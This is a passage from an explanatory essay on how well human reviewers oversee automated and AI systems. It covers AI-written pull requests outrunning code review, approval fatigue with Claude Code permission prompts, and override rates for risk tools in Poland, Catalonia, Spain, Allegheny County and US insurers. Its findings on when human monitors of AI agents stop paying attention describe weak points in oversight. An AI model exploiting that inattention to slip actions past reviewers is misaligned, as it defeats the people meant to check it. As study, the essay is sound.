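AI can increase a reviewer's workload by producing more for her to review. Software companies are a good place to see this because they keep detailed records. Developers submit each change to a program as a *pull request*, which a colleague normally reads before anyone merges it into the main code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

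| Measure | Before the increase | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a human reviewer's written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| Pull requests eventually merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. The company also had more active developers, so total output roughly tripled. The number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled.

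The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of effort for careful review and to have clicked "approve" on everything else. That would fit Lipsky's account of rationed attention.

The company as a whole did not review less, however. The share of work reviewed fell mostly because review did not keep up with the extra work. For every 100 pull requests before the increase, there were about 310 at the end. The shares in the table imply that the number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65, while the number that no human reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

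He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. They describe the merge rate as essentially flat, but it fell from 91% to 85%, so the share of pull requests that nobody merged grew by two thirds. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature.

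This is only partly reassuring, because developers can't revert a bad change unless someone notices the problem, and they often fix faults with new code instead. In the statistical model, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall (1.8 times). He and colleagues could not tell whether those fixes repaired old faults or new ones, and they say their measures miss many defects, incidents and long-term maintenance problems.

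A reviewer may approve code without comment because she didn't look at it or because it was fine. The automated reviewers might have caught the simpler mistakes first, leaving her less to comment on. Late in the study, the company also began to approve some pull requests automatically, so part of the decline in human review was due to a management decision.

When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. So reviewers did not simply approve AI code without checking it. The volume of code could still reduce scrutiny across the company, even if reviewers looked more carefully at an individual AI-written change than at other changes.

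Results from other software projects are also mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, across 224 organisations, pull requests with traces of AI were less likely to receive human review, typically by about 8 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so a minority of very productive people may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests by a person working with AI closed without an explicit review.

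*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five AI agents attracted more comments on average than human ones, even though projects merged them faster. But comments are not always a sign of human attention. Review bots wrote about half of the comments at the company He and colleagues studied.

### Warnings and permission prompts

Reviewers can also face too many small decisions. Hospital software interrupts doctors with warnings about drug interactions or allergies, and a doctor who sees too many may start to dismiss them unread, a habit that researchers call *alert fatigue*. Here carelessness leads to more overrides, because dismissing the warning is the quick option. But a doctor may be right to dismiss most warnings if most are irrelevant to the patient.

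Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argue in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* that human watchfulness is too unreliable to keep medical AI safe, and suggest designing systems to support it. Their article is a commentary and presents no new data on how often doctors miss things.

Programmers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, face similar interruptions. In its manual mode, the agent asks permission before it runs many commands. Anthropic (2026) reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users approve 97% of these prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and warned of "approval fatigue".

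An approval rate, like an override rate, proves little by itself, because nearly all of the commands may deserve approval. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they are willing to say no. But users can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, while most permission prompts are for routine commands that they have no reason to refuse.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The text was fake, so approving it did no harm. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after fifty or more prompts.

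Refusing prompts at random, at the usual rate of 3%, would have caught about 3% of the planted commands. So the testers were paying some attention at first, but after fifty prompts they did little better than chance.

This experiment shows that reviewers missed errors they could have caught, which the approval rate does not show. The exact numbers warrant caution, though. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual, but they were not working on their own projects, and a programmer whose own files were at risk might read more closely.

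The decline over a session may also partly reflect which people reached the later prompts, since those who click without reading could get through more of them. Anthropic published the results to support replacing most of these prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that manual review works badly.

By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had already reduced the number of prompts they saw by writing rules that automatically allowed certain shell commands. Nearly all of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. The approval rate excludes these commands because no one had to approve them. An agency that looked only at the cases its reviewers handled could similarly overlook those it no longer sent for review.

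### Fewer files, or more minutes for each one

The patent study is the strongest evidence that less time per case makes professionals skip difficult checks and accept more of what they review. It covers only one agency, but given its scale and design, chance or differences between examiners are unlikely to explain the result. It is fairly safe to infer that the result extends to benefits decisions where the contrary evidence takes effort to find. The size of the effect could be very different, because an officer with nine minutes per file has far less time to begin with than an examiner with nineteen hours.

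It is less clear that an automated recommendation makes time pressure more harmful. The pathologists relied on the AI slightly more when they hurried, but they abandoned the same number of correct judgements. A good system may even prevent some of the mistakes that haste would otherwise cause.

It is also uncertain whether giving the time back would restore the scrutiny. The patent examiners lost hours at every promotion and never regained them, so their experience doesn't show what would happen. Lipsky's account of routines gives some reason to doubt that the scrutiny would return.

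An agency that wants to lighten the officer's load could halve her queue from fifty files to twenty-five, which would give her eighteen minutes for each. Or it could keep all fifty and have a colleague prepare the documents, so that a full check fits into nine minutes. Both should help if time per file is the main problem. But if her attention fades after many similar decisions, as the permission-prompt results suggest, she could still sign the last twenty files without reading them under the second option.

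## Records of systems in use: how often officials depart from the recommendation

A welfare office can't plant false fraud scores in real people's files the way Anthropic could plant a dangerous command among routine prompts. Most agencies only have a log of how often their staff change a recommendation. Auditors and journalists often quote the resulting override rate, which is about 5% or lower for several European systems. A rate that low suggests rubber-stamping but, as with the officer's fifty files, can't establish it alone.

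### Two reviewers who both override 3%

Reviewers with the same override rate can differ widely in accuracy. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 30 are wrong. A reviewer who overrides exactly those 30 leaves no errors. A reviewer who overrides 30 at random also has an override rate of 3%, but catches only about one error, because 3% of 30 is 0.9. She leaves about 29 errors in place and adds about 29 more by overriding correct recommendations. About 58 decisions are then wrong, compared with 30 if nobody had reviewed them.

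To tell the two reviewers apart, the agency could ask someone to redo the overridden files without seeing the recommendation or the reviewer's decision. The new decisions would match all 30 of the first reviewer's overrides, but only about one of the second reviewer's.

This check would miss a reviewer who correctly overrides ten files but overlooks 20 other errors. To find those errors, the agency also has to redo some of the 990 files she accepted, which is much more work. A random sample of 100 of these files would contain two errors on average, and about one sample in eight would contain none.

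Redoing the file doesn't work as well when the recommendation is a prediction. If a prisoner with a high risk score stays in prison, nobody finds out whether he would have reoffended if released. If a prisoner with a low score is released and reoffends, the score may still have been reasonable, because some low-risk prisoners do reoffend. Outcomes can show whether scores are accurate across many people, but they rarely show that a reviewer should have overridden the score in a particular case.

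### Low override rates in Poland, Catalonia and Spain

| System | What it rates | Share of ratings that officials changed | Date of the figure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish profiling tool | How employable an unemployed person is | 0.58% | 2015 | Abolished in 2019 |
| RisCanvi, Catalonia | The risk that a prisoner reoffends or causes harm | At most about 5% | Before the AI Act became law | In use |
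| VioGén, Spain | The risk of further violence against a woman | About 5% | 2014, and again in 2024 | VioGén-2 replaced it in October 2024 |

From 2014, Polish job centres used a computerised questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles. About a third were put in the lowest profile, which excluded them from most kinds of help. Counsellors could change the result, but they had to type a justification, and the software warned them that it recorded every change. They changed the result in 0.58% of cases, according to a 2015 letter from the labour ministry cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*.

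The same letter reports that 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once. The average counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people in 2014. If each counsellor profiled that many people once, changing 0.58% of profiles works out at about 1.4 changes per counsellor, or nearly three for each one who ever made a change. So about half the counsellors knew how to overrule the tool but did so very rarely.

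Counsellors had little time to find reasons to depart from the recommendation more often. In 2015, 69% of the interviews took four minutes at most, which leaves about 15 seconds for each of the 16 questions that the counsellor had to fill in. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* attributes the low rate mostly to lack of time, and also to fear of repercussions from supervisors.

The staff seem to have had little faith in the profiles they left unchanged. In a government evaluation that AlgorithmWatch describes, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. The state audit office found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory. Probably more than six profiles in a thousand were wrong. But a correct profile can also be useless, for example when the job centre has nothing to offer the person, so we can't tell from the complaints how many profiles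 the counsellors should have changed.

The 0.58% also leaves out the judgement counsellors used before the computer produced a profile. The questionnaire listed 22 possible obstacles to finding work, and homelessness was not one of them. One counsellor told the researchers that she ticked "too much competition" for a homeless person whose main problem was the lack of an address, and a lack of job-seeking skills for one whose main problem was hygiene. A counsellor can therefore influence the profile through the answers she chooses, without overriding it. She may not choose well, and the unemployed person couldn't see which answers she had ticked.

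Poland's Constitutional Tribunal criticised the lack of a legal framework for requesting a change of profile. It ruled in 2018 that parliament should have specified in statute which data the tool could use, and the government then abandoned the tool. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, by the same two sociologists, gives the tool's lifetime as 2014 to 2019.

The figure for RisCanvi is much less certain because it is an official's estimate. In an interview for AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, said the algorithm's result matches the final rating "in 95% of cases, if not more". This implies an override rate of at most about 5%. About 750 staff worked with the tool every day, and roughly 100 of them were validators, who decided whether the risk level fitted the data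 their colleagues had entered.

RisCanvi's published error rates look worryingly high beside how often officials depart from its recommendations. A 2014 report found that it rated 77% of the prisoners who later reoffended as medium or high risk (its sensitivity) and 57% of those who did not as low risk (its specificity). An outside researcher calculated from the same data that 82% of the prisoners it rated medium or high risk did not reoffend.

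These figures are consistent only if about 110 of every 1,000 prisoners reoffended. RisCanvi would have rated 85 of them medium or high risk, along with 383 people who did not reoffend. If the validators changed 50 ratings, and every change lowered a non-reoffender to low risk, 333 of those 383 people would still have been rated medium or high.

The validators may not be to blame for that. About 18% of the flagged prisoners reoffended, compared with about 5% of the others, so the ratings contained some information. But a validator could not tell from the rating alone which flagged prisoners were among the 82% who would not reoffend. She could improve on it only if she knew something relevant that the questionnaire didn't capture, and the report does not say how often that happened. The Catalan government has revised RisCanvi since 2014 to reduce false alarms, so the two sets of figures describe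 different versions.

Later assessments were more favourable. Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who has studied RisCanvi, says that it is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient. The justice department told Ara that an external audit in 2023 found a "robust predictive capacity". According to Euronews (2024), the audit firm Dribia found no "serious discriminatory biases" by age, gender or nationality in data from 2015 to 2020. But it also found that the algorithm failed to detect that prisoners under 30 who had been violent in prison were likely to reoffend. Validators could correct for this weakness if told about it, but whether they did cannot be inferred from the overall match of 95%.

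### What the 95% figure for VioGén leaves out

Spanish police have used VioGén since 2007 to decide how much protection to give women who report violence by a partner or former partner. By January 2025 they had made more than 7.1 million risk assessments with it, according to the Interior Ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025).

The widely quoted figure that police accept VioGén's scores about 95% of the time has two origins. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) takes it from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona, not from the audit's own data. Officials also gave the figure to the New York Times, whose investigation The Star republished as *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024).

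Police officers left 95% of the scores unaltered. Eticas reports this as "95% of police officers" and uses it as part of its evidence that officers are delegating their agency to the system. But the share of scores left unaltered can be very different from the share of officers who never alter one. In the Polish case, counsellors left over 99% of profiles unchanged, yet half of the counsellors had changed at least one.

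The rules may also have kept the departure rate down. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that officers can raise the score if they see a higher risk, but doesn't mention lowering it. If officers could only raise scores, an officer who thought a score was too high had to leave it unchanged and would have been recorded as agreeing with it.

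The strongest sign that officers should have intervened more comes from the deaths. The New York Times examined a judicial review of 98 homicides and found that VioGén had rated 55 of the women as being at negligible or low risk. The scores could still have been useful. If, for illustration, 80% of all the women assessed had one of those two ratings, the other 20% would account for 43 of the 98 deaths and would have been about three times as likely to be killed as the women rated lower.

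The same newspaper reported that 14% of women with a low rating later reported further harm. An officer with 100 such women on her list would have had to work out which 14 were in danger. A researcher could find out whether that was possible by searching the 55 files for evidence that the officer had at the time but that was not used in the score, such as a threat the woman mentioned in her interview. The researcher would also need to read the files of women who came to no harm, because threats that look decisive after a murder may appear in many other cases.

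Both figures describe the old system. Spain introduced VioGén-2 in October 2024 (Ministry of Territorial Policy, *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure*, 2025), and new police rules took effect in mid-2025. For especially serious cases, the system now automatically recommends that judges and prosecutors obtain a further expert assessment (Interior Ministry, *Datos Estadísticos Sistema VioGén*, 2025). This may do little to help a woman whose risk is wrongly rated low. The Madrid regional government has asked for a review of the new risk protocols because three of the last four women killed in the region had a low rating (Comunidad de Madrid), but four deaths are too few to judge the new version by.

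### The fault in Allegheny County

Nobody could ethically slip false scores into reports of child abuse, but in Allegheny County it happened by accident.

Call workers there decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect should be investigated. Since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20. The score comes from two models, which use government records to estimate how likely a child is to be removed from home and how likely the hotline is to receive another call about the child. If the removal score is 18 or higher, the software labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to drop it.

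The county later discovered that database queries had been returning zeros for some of the model's inputs. A family with a long history of welfare cases could therefore appear to have none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores workers should have seen and compared them with those shown on screen. Their data cover 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017. They left out calls that the law required the county to investigate, because workers had no choice about those.

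Workers did not simply follow the score on the screen. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the correct score was higher, and around 30% of the rest. If they had followed the displayed score alone, calls with the same displayed score would have had the same chance of an investigation.

Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They sent 66% of all "mandatory" cases for investigation, and 57% of those labelled mandatory only because of an error. They rejected the other 43% of these false labels, even though each rejection needed a supervisor's approval. For displayed scores below the top range, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no such clear difference in how workers treated inflated and correct scores.

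The 57% is not a rate of commission errors, because a call that should have scored 17 instead of 18 might well deserve an investigation, and workers sent about 45% of all calls for investigation.

The most plausible reason for the good results is that workers had other information. They heard the call themselves, and they could open the county's records, which still contained the correct family history when the score had used a zero. They had also made these decisions without a score before 2016, so they knew how to read the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether workers who joined later would do as well. Bainbridge had the same worry about the second generation of operators.

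The software did not explain its scores. If it had listed the inputs, a worker might have noticed that they wrongly showed no history for a family she knew well. But De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that she might also have trusted the list and never opened the original records.

The result could also mean that workers ignored the score completely and relied on the records. Their decisions would still have matched the corrected score better than the displayed one, because the corrected score summarises those records. De-Arteaga and colleagues reply that behaviour did change after August 2016. The share of calls with a correct removal score of 18 or more that workers investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

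However, workers investigated these high-risk calls at about the same rate whatever score appeared on the screen, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. If the score made so little difference, it is odd that the rate rose when the county introduced it. Perhaps the new system led workers to consult the records more often. The data can't show whether this happened, which matters because workers who weren't using the score weren't catching its errors either.

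The corrected score can also be wrong about a family, so De-Arteaga and colleagues looked at what happened after an investigation. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. This supports the call workers' choices, although the social workers may have relied on some of the same records.

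Allegheny County is a counterexample to Green's claim that people mostly cannot oversee algorithms. It is more relevant than most laboratory studies because trained staff were handling actual reports about children. But the faulty scores did not occur at random. The zeros could hide a family's history only if the family had one, so in most of these cases the records contained something for workers to find.

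### Judges who go their own way

American judges, unlike Polish job counsellors, have a reputation for departing from recommendations. In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk assessment when setting bail. The economist Megan Stevenson studied more than a million criminal cases there in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). The law changed how judges set bail, but it only slightly increased the number of people released before trial, and the judges gradually returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crimes by people awaiting trial also rose, so the reform did not deliver its promise of more releases without harm to public safety.

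Overrides can also make a system less fair. Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), as De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise it, found that the racial gap in incarceration in Kentucky grew after the change, for two reasons. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more, and judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

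An overall override rate would hide this racial gap. Suppose a judge rejects release recommendations for 40 of 100 low-risk Black defendants and 30 of 100 low-risk white defendants. Her overall rate is 35%, the same as if she had rejected 35 in each group. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention once she allowed for different regional trends. Part of the gap Albright found comes from differences between counties, which makes the two findings easier to reconcile.

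In Allegheny County, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no such pattern. After the county introduced the score, workers investigated slightly fewer of the calls about Black children and slightly more of those about white children.

Judges may also depart from a score because they have aims that it doesn't measure. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied felony sentencing in Virginia. In response to the scores, judges gave longer sentences to high-scoring defendants and shorter sentences to low-scoring ones. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending, and the judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

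Part of the reason was age. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so they get high scores, but courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency, and the judges continued to do so. Those overrides were mistakes if the only aim is to prevent crime, but they were justified if a sentence should also reflect how much the person is to blame, which the score left out.

None of these studies can show directly whether a judge would have decided better without the score, but a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, comes closer. Researchers calculated a score called the Public Safety Assessment for every arrested person, but gave it to the judge only in randomly chosen cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in preliminary data, the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what the arrested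 people did afterwards.

In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024) analysed the same trial and found that seeing the recommendation did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions about cash bail. Following the recommendations automatically would generally have given worse results than leaving the decision to the judge. De-Arteaga and colleagues report a consensus that risk assessments have disappointed largely because judges vary so much in how far they comply, but more compliance would not have helped in Dane County.

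Judges can sometimes recognise a bad recommendation, too. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of Maryland, where people had made mistakes calculating the recommended sentences. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high, but for violent offences they were more likely to go along with those that were mistakenly low. The judges caught errors in only one direction, as the Allegheny call workers mostly did, but the call workers caught scores that were too low.

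### Why job counsellors and call workers behaved so differently

Officials can depart from recommendations too little or too much. The Polish counsellors almost certainly changed too few profiles, given their own offices' low opinion of the tool. The Kentucky judges overrode too many recommendations for Black defendants, unless something that the risk ratings missed justified the racial difference.

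Allegheny call workers rejected 34% of the "mandatory" labels, while Polish counsellors changed 0.58% of the profiles. Obstacles to overriding do not explain this difference by themselves, because the call workers had to persuade a supervisor, which sounds harder than writing a justification, as the counsellors had to do.

A better explanation is what the two groups knew. The call worker had the conversation and the records, and took no part in calculating the score. The counsellor had a five-minute interview and had typed most of the answers into the questionnaire herself. By the time the profile appeared, she had usually put what she knew into it, so she had little other information with which to dispute it. The homeless jobseeker is an exception, because the counsellor knew something important that the form had no box for.

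The systems also differed in what officials had to do. The Polish software proposed a decision, which took effect unless the counsellor intervened. A risk score of 12 in Allegheny County does not recommend an action, so the worker has to decide in any case, as does a judge with a risk report. For most such scores, it isn't clear what would count as an override. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that people defer more when a system recommends a specific action. It also means that rates of 34% and 0.58% do not measure quite the same behaviour.

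Judges also had independent information and long experience of deciding without a score, but that did not reliably lead to better outcomes. A call worker can open the records and see that a score has missed three earlier investigations, whereas a judge who thinks a defendant looks dangerous has no record to check that impression against. If she detains him, she will never learn whether she was right.

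These comparisons involve a handful of systems that differ in many ways, and nobody has varied one difference while holding the others fixed. In the benefits office, they would be a reason to give the officer direct access to the tenancy register and to ask for her decision before the software proposes one. Neither change would much help an officer who already knows the score is wrong but expects trouble for saying so.

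## Investigations and lawsuits: how organisations shape the review

Most public knowledge of how organisations shape human review comes from leaked documents, former employees, official inquiries and lawsuits. Override logs don't show what an officer expects to happen if she overrides the system, whether she could open the file, or what her manager counts at the end of the month.

Findings by courts and inquiries carry the most weight among these sources, because a court or inquiry has usually heard both sides. A claimant's accusation carries the least, and journalists' reports fall somewhere in between, depending on what documents the journalists have seen. In two of the largest cases, against the American health insurers Cigna and UnitedHealth, no court has yet decided whether the human review was genuine.

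### Time: 1.2 seconds per claim

In 2023 the investigative newsroom ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described how Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". The system holds a list of the conditions for which Cigna considers a given test or treatment acceptable, and it marks a claim for refusal if the claim doesn't match the list. Many American states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds, so a Cigna doctor signs the refusals in batches.

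Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors refused over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed. Another told the reporters that handling fifty claims took ten seconds.

This is much better evidence of rubber-stamping than a low override rate, because nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. But the doctors may not have been short of time. According to former employees, the doctors didn't see any patient records in this process, so they had little to spend time on. More time per claim would have changed nothing unless Cigna had also given them the file and a reason to read it. Cigna sent each doctor a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled.

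A proper review was never likely because it could cost more than it saved. Alan Muney, the former executive who led the team that built PxDx, said that small claims used to cost more to review than to pay, so Cigna just paid them. PxDx therefore mostly replaced automatic payment rather than careful reading. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per refusal. Former executives estimated that an ordinary refusal cost up to a few hundred dollars, so careful review could have wiped out the whole saving.

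Muney said that the system picked out claims that Cigna had a right to refuse. Some surely were, but the records don't show how many were not. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test which confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no previous deficiency, although the purpose of the test was to find out whether he had one. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal.

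Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the reviews happen after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from getting care, although patients can still end up with the bill.

Policyholders sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they allege that Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny thousands of claims in bulk without meaningful medical review. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd let some plaintiffs continue with claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). He dismissed the claims for denied benefits but let the plaintiffs amend them (Bloomberg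 Government, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead*, 2025).

The judge also accepted Cigna's argument that three of the six plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, as InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* explains. A patient who gets a refusal letter has no obvious way to tell which system produced it. Cigna (2025) denied in its formal answer that PxDx is an "algorithm".

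According to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), one more plaintiff withdrew in August 2026, which left two. Later that month the two sides proposed a deadline of 29 October for the plaintiffs to apply to represent a wider class of patients. Their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) sets out the existing timetable, with the trial in November 2027.

### Targets: within 1% of the prediction

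Journalists reported that naviHealth had a target tied to the algorithm's output. Such a target puts much more direct pressure on a reviewer to agree with the algorithm than Cigna's scorecards, which counted cases.

In 2020 UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, which manages care after a hospital stay for Medicare Advantage plans. Through these plans, private insurers provide public health cover, mainly to older Americans. naviHealth's nH Predict program compares a patient with 6 million others in a database and estimates how long she will need to stay in a nursing home.

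Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the medical news site STAT described one such patient in a March 2023 article, reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* entry. Frances Walter, 85, had a shattered shoulder, and nH Predict estimated a stay of 16.6 days. Her insurer, a client of naviHealth, stopped paying on the 17th day. Her medical notes showed she couldn't dress or go to the bathroom without help. A federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found she was owed the cost of more than three weeks of treatment.

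Later in the series, the reporters found that the company had an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and that employees who didn't follow the predictions closely could lose their jobs, according to STAT's prize entry, *Denied by AI* (Online Journalism Awards).

Suppose a care coordinator has 100 patients, each with a predicted stay of 16.6 days. Their predicted stays total 1,660 days, so a 1% margin gives her 16.6 extra days to share among them. One patient like Walter, who needed three more weeks, would use more than that. The coordinator could still disagree with the algorithm about one patient, but she would have to take the days from another patient.

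Even if the algorithm is accurate on average, long and short stays won't cancel out well enough over 100 patients for a coordinator to reliably meet a 1% target. If individual stays typically differ from the prediction by eight days, the average for 100 patients will typically be off by 0.8 days, or about 5%. A coordinator who only did what was right for her patients would then miss the target about five times out of six. The target is more reasonable if the company applied it only to its total across many thousands of patients, but then it is hard to see why individual employees would have to follow each prediction so closely.

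UnitedHealth rejects this account. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes naviHealth's roughly 2,000 care coordinators as nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals who can approve care but can't deny it. They refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on nH Predict. According to the memorandum, coordinators use the program to plan discharges and to help choose dates for reviewing whether a patient still needs to stay.

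A coordinator under pressure to end stays on schedule can refer a patient to a physician around the predicted end date. Even if the physician never sees the prediction and judges the case honestly, the algorithm has still influenced which patients' care is considered for refusal, and when. STAT and UnitedHealth could therefore both be right about much of this.

According to records STAT obtained, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day estimate two days before the denial, when asserting that Walter no longer qualified for care. This casts some doubt on the claim that the program plays no part in physicians' decisions, though it doesn't prove that the director relied on the estimate. The case also dates from 2019, before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth, and involved another insurer.

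*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, also examined how insurers handled requests for care after a hospital stay. UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of these requests in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Medicare Advantage plans 'intentionally using prior authorization to boost profits'*. The company said the Senate report mischaracterised its practices and ignored official criteria that demanded greater scrutiny of such care.

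The doubling is weak evidence about the targets, because it involved requests for approval in advance, whereas the targets concerned how long patients stayed once they were in a nursing home. The figures are equally consistent with a general decision to be stricter. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to UnitedHealthcare about the matter again in July.

Better evidence may come from a lawsuit that patients and their families brought in Minnesota in November 2023. According to The Hospitalist, they allege that the company disciplined employees who departed from the predictions. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two contract claims that survived depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

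In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents, going back to November 2017, about the evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors. She did not decide whether nH Predict is used to make coverage decisions, which is a question for a later stage (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026)). If the company enforced a 1% target, these documents should show it.

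In September 2026, UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) again denied the allegations and noted that the court had not certified a class. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to apply for certification and required the case to be ready for trial around December 2027. Those dates may slip, because the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) extended one deadline in September and asked the parties to propose changes to the others.

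### Paperwork: a reason to reject, but not to accept

An organisation can also discourage disagreement through the design of a form. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which makes recommendations to immigration officials about their cases. Documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained through freedom of information requests indicate that officials have to write down a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one.

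Requiring officials to explain rejections in writing mostly suppresses the doubtful ones. An official who is certain that a recommendation is wrong will probably spend five minutes explaining why. But suppose she is unsure, and considers wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting it to be as bad as losing 20 minutes of her time. Without the paperwork, she should reject the recommendation whenever she is more than 50% sure that it is wrong. With five minutes of writing, she needs to be more than 62.5% sure. Nobody would notice a pattern in the suppressed rejections without looking for it.

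Requiring officials to give reasons when they reject a recommendation helps an agency find faults in its tool and spot officials who overrule it on a hunch. But officials who wrongly accept a recommendation leave no such record, so an auditor learns much more about rejections than acceptances. Requiring reasons for both would be fairer, although officials with long queues would probably start pasting in the same sentence each time.

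Obstacles like this don't always make reviewers agree with the tool, as the contrast between Poland's job counsellors and Allegheny County's call workers showed. Nobody has published override rates for IPIC that would show how much its form matters. The Home Office says the tool follows rules to help prioritise work and that an official reviews every recommendation. The campaign group Privacy International complained to the UK's data protection regulator in 2025, but its reading of the documents is not an official finding.

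### Missing information: a flag without a reason

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a risk model to score applications, and officials manually checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these officials received no information about why the model had flagged an application.

An official in that position has to search the whole file for something wrong without knowing what it might be. The flag itself gives her reason to be suspicious. If she finds a missing signature or a small discrepancy in the hours of childcare, she may well conclude that this is why the model flagged the file, even if the actual reason was different.

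In this case, it sometimes was, since nationality was among the model's risk factors. The experiments with explanations give little reason to think that a list of factors would have made officials much better at judging individual families. But explanations can still help to expose a bad system. An official who saw "not a Dutch citizen" on her screen week after week could have worked out that something was wrong with the model and told somebody.

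The findings against the tax authority are much firmer than those in the American cases. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. A year later, the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. The government set up a compensation scheme that was still handling families' cases years later.

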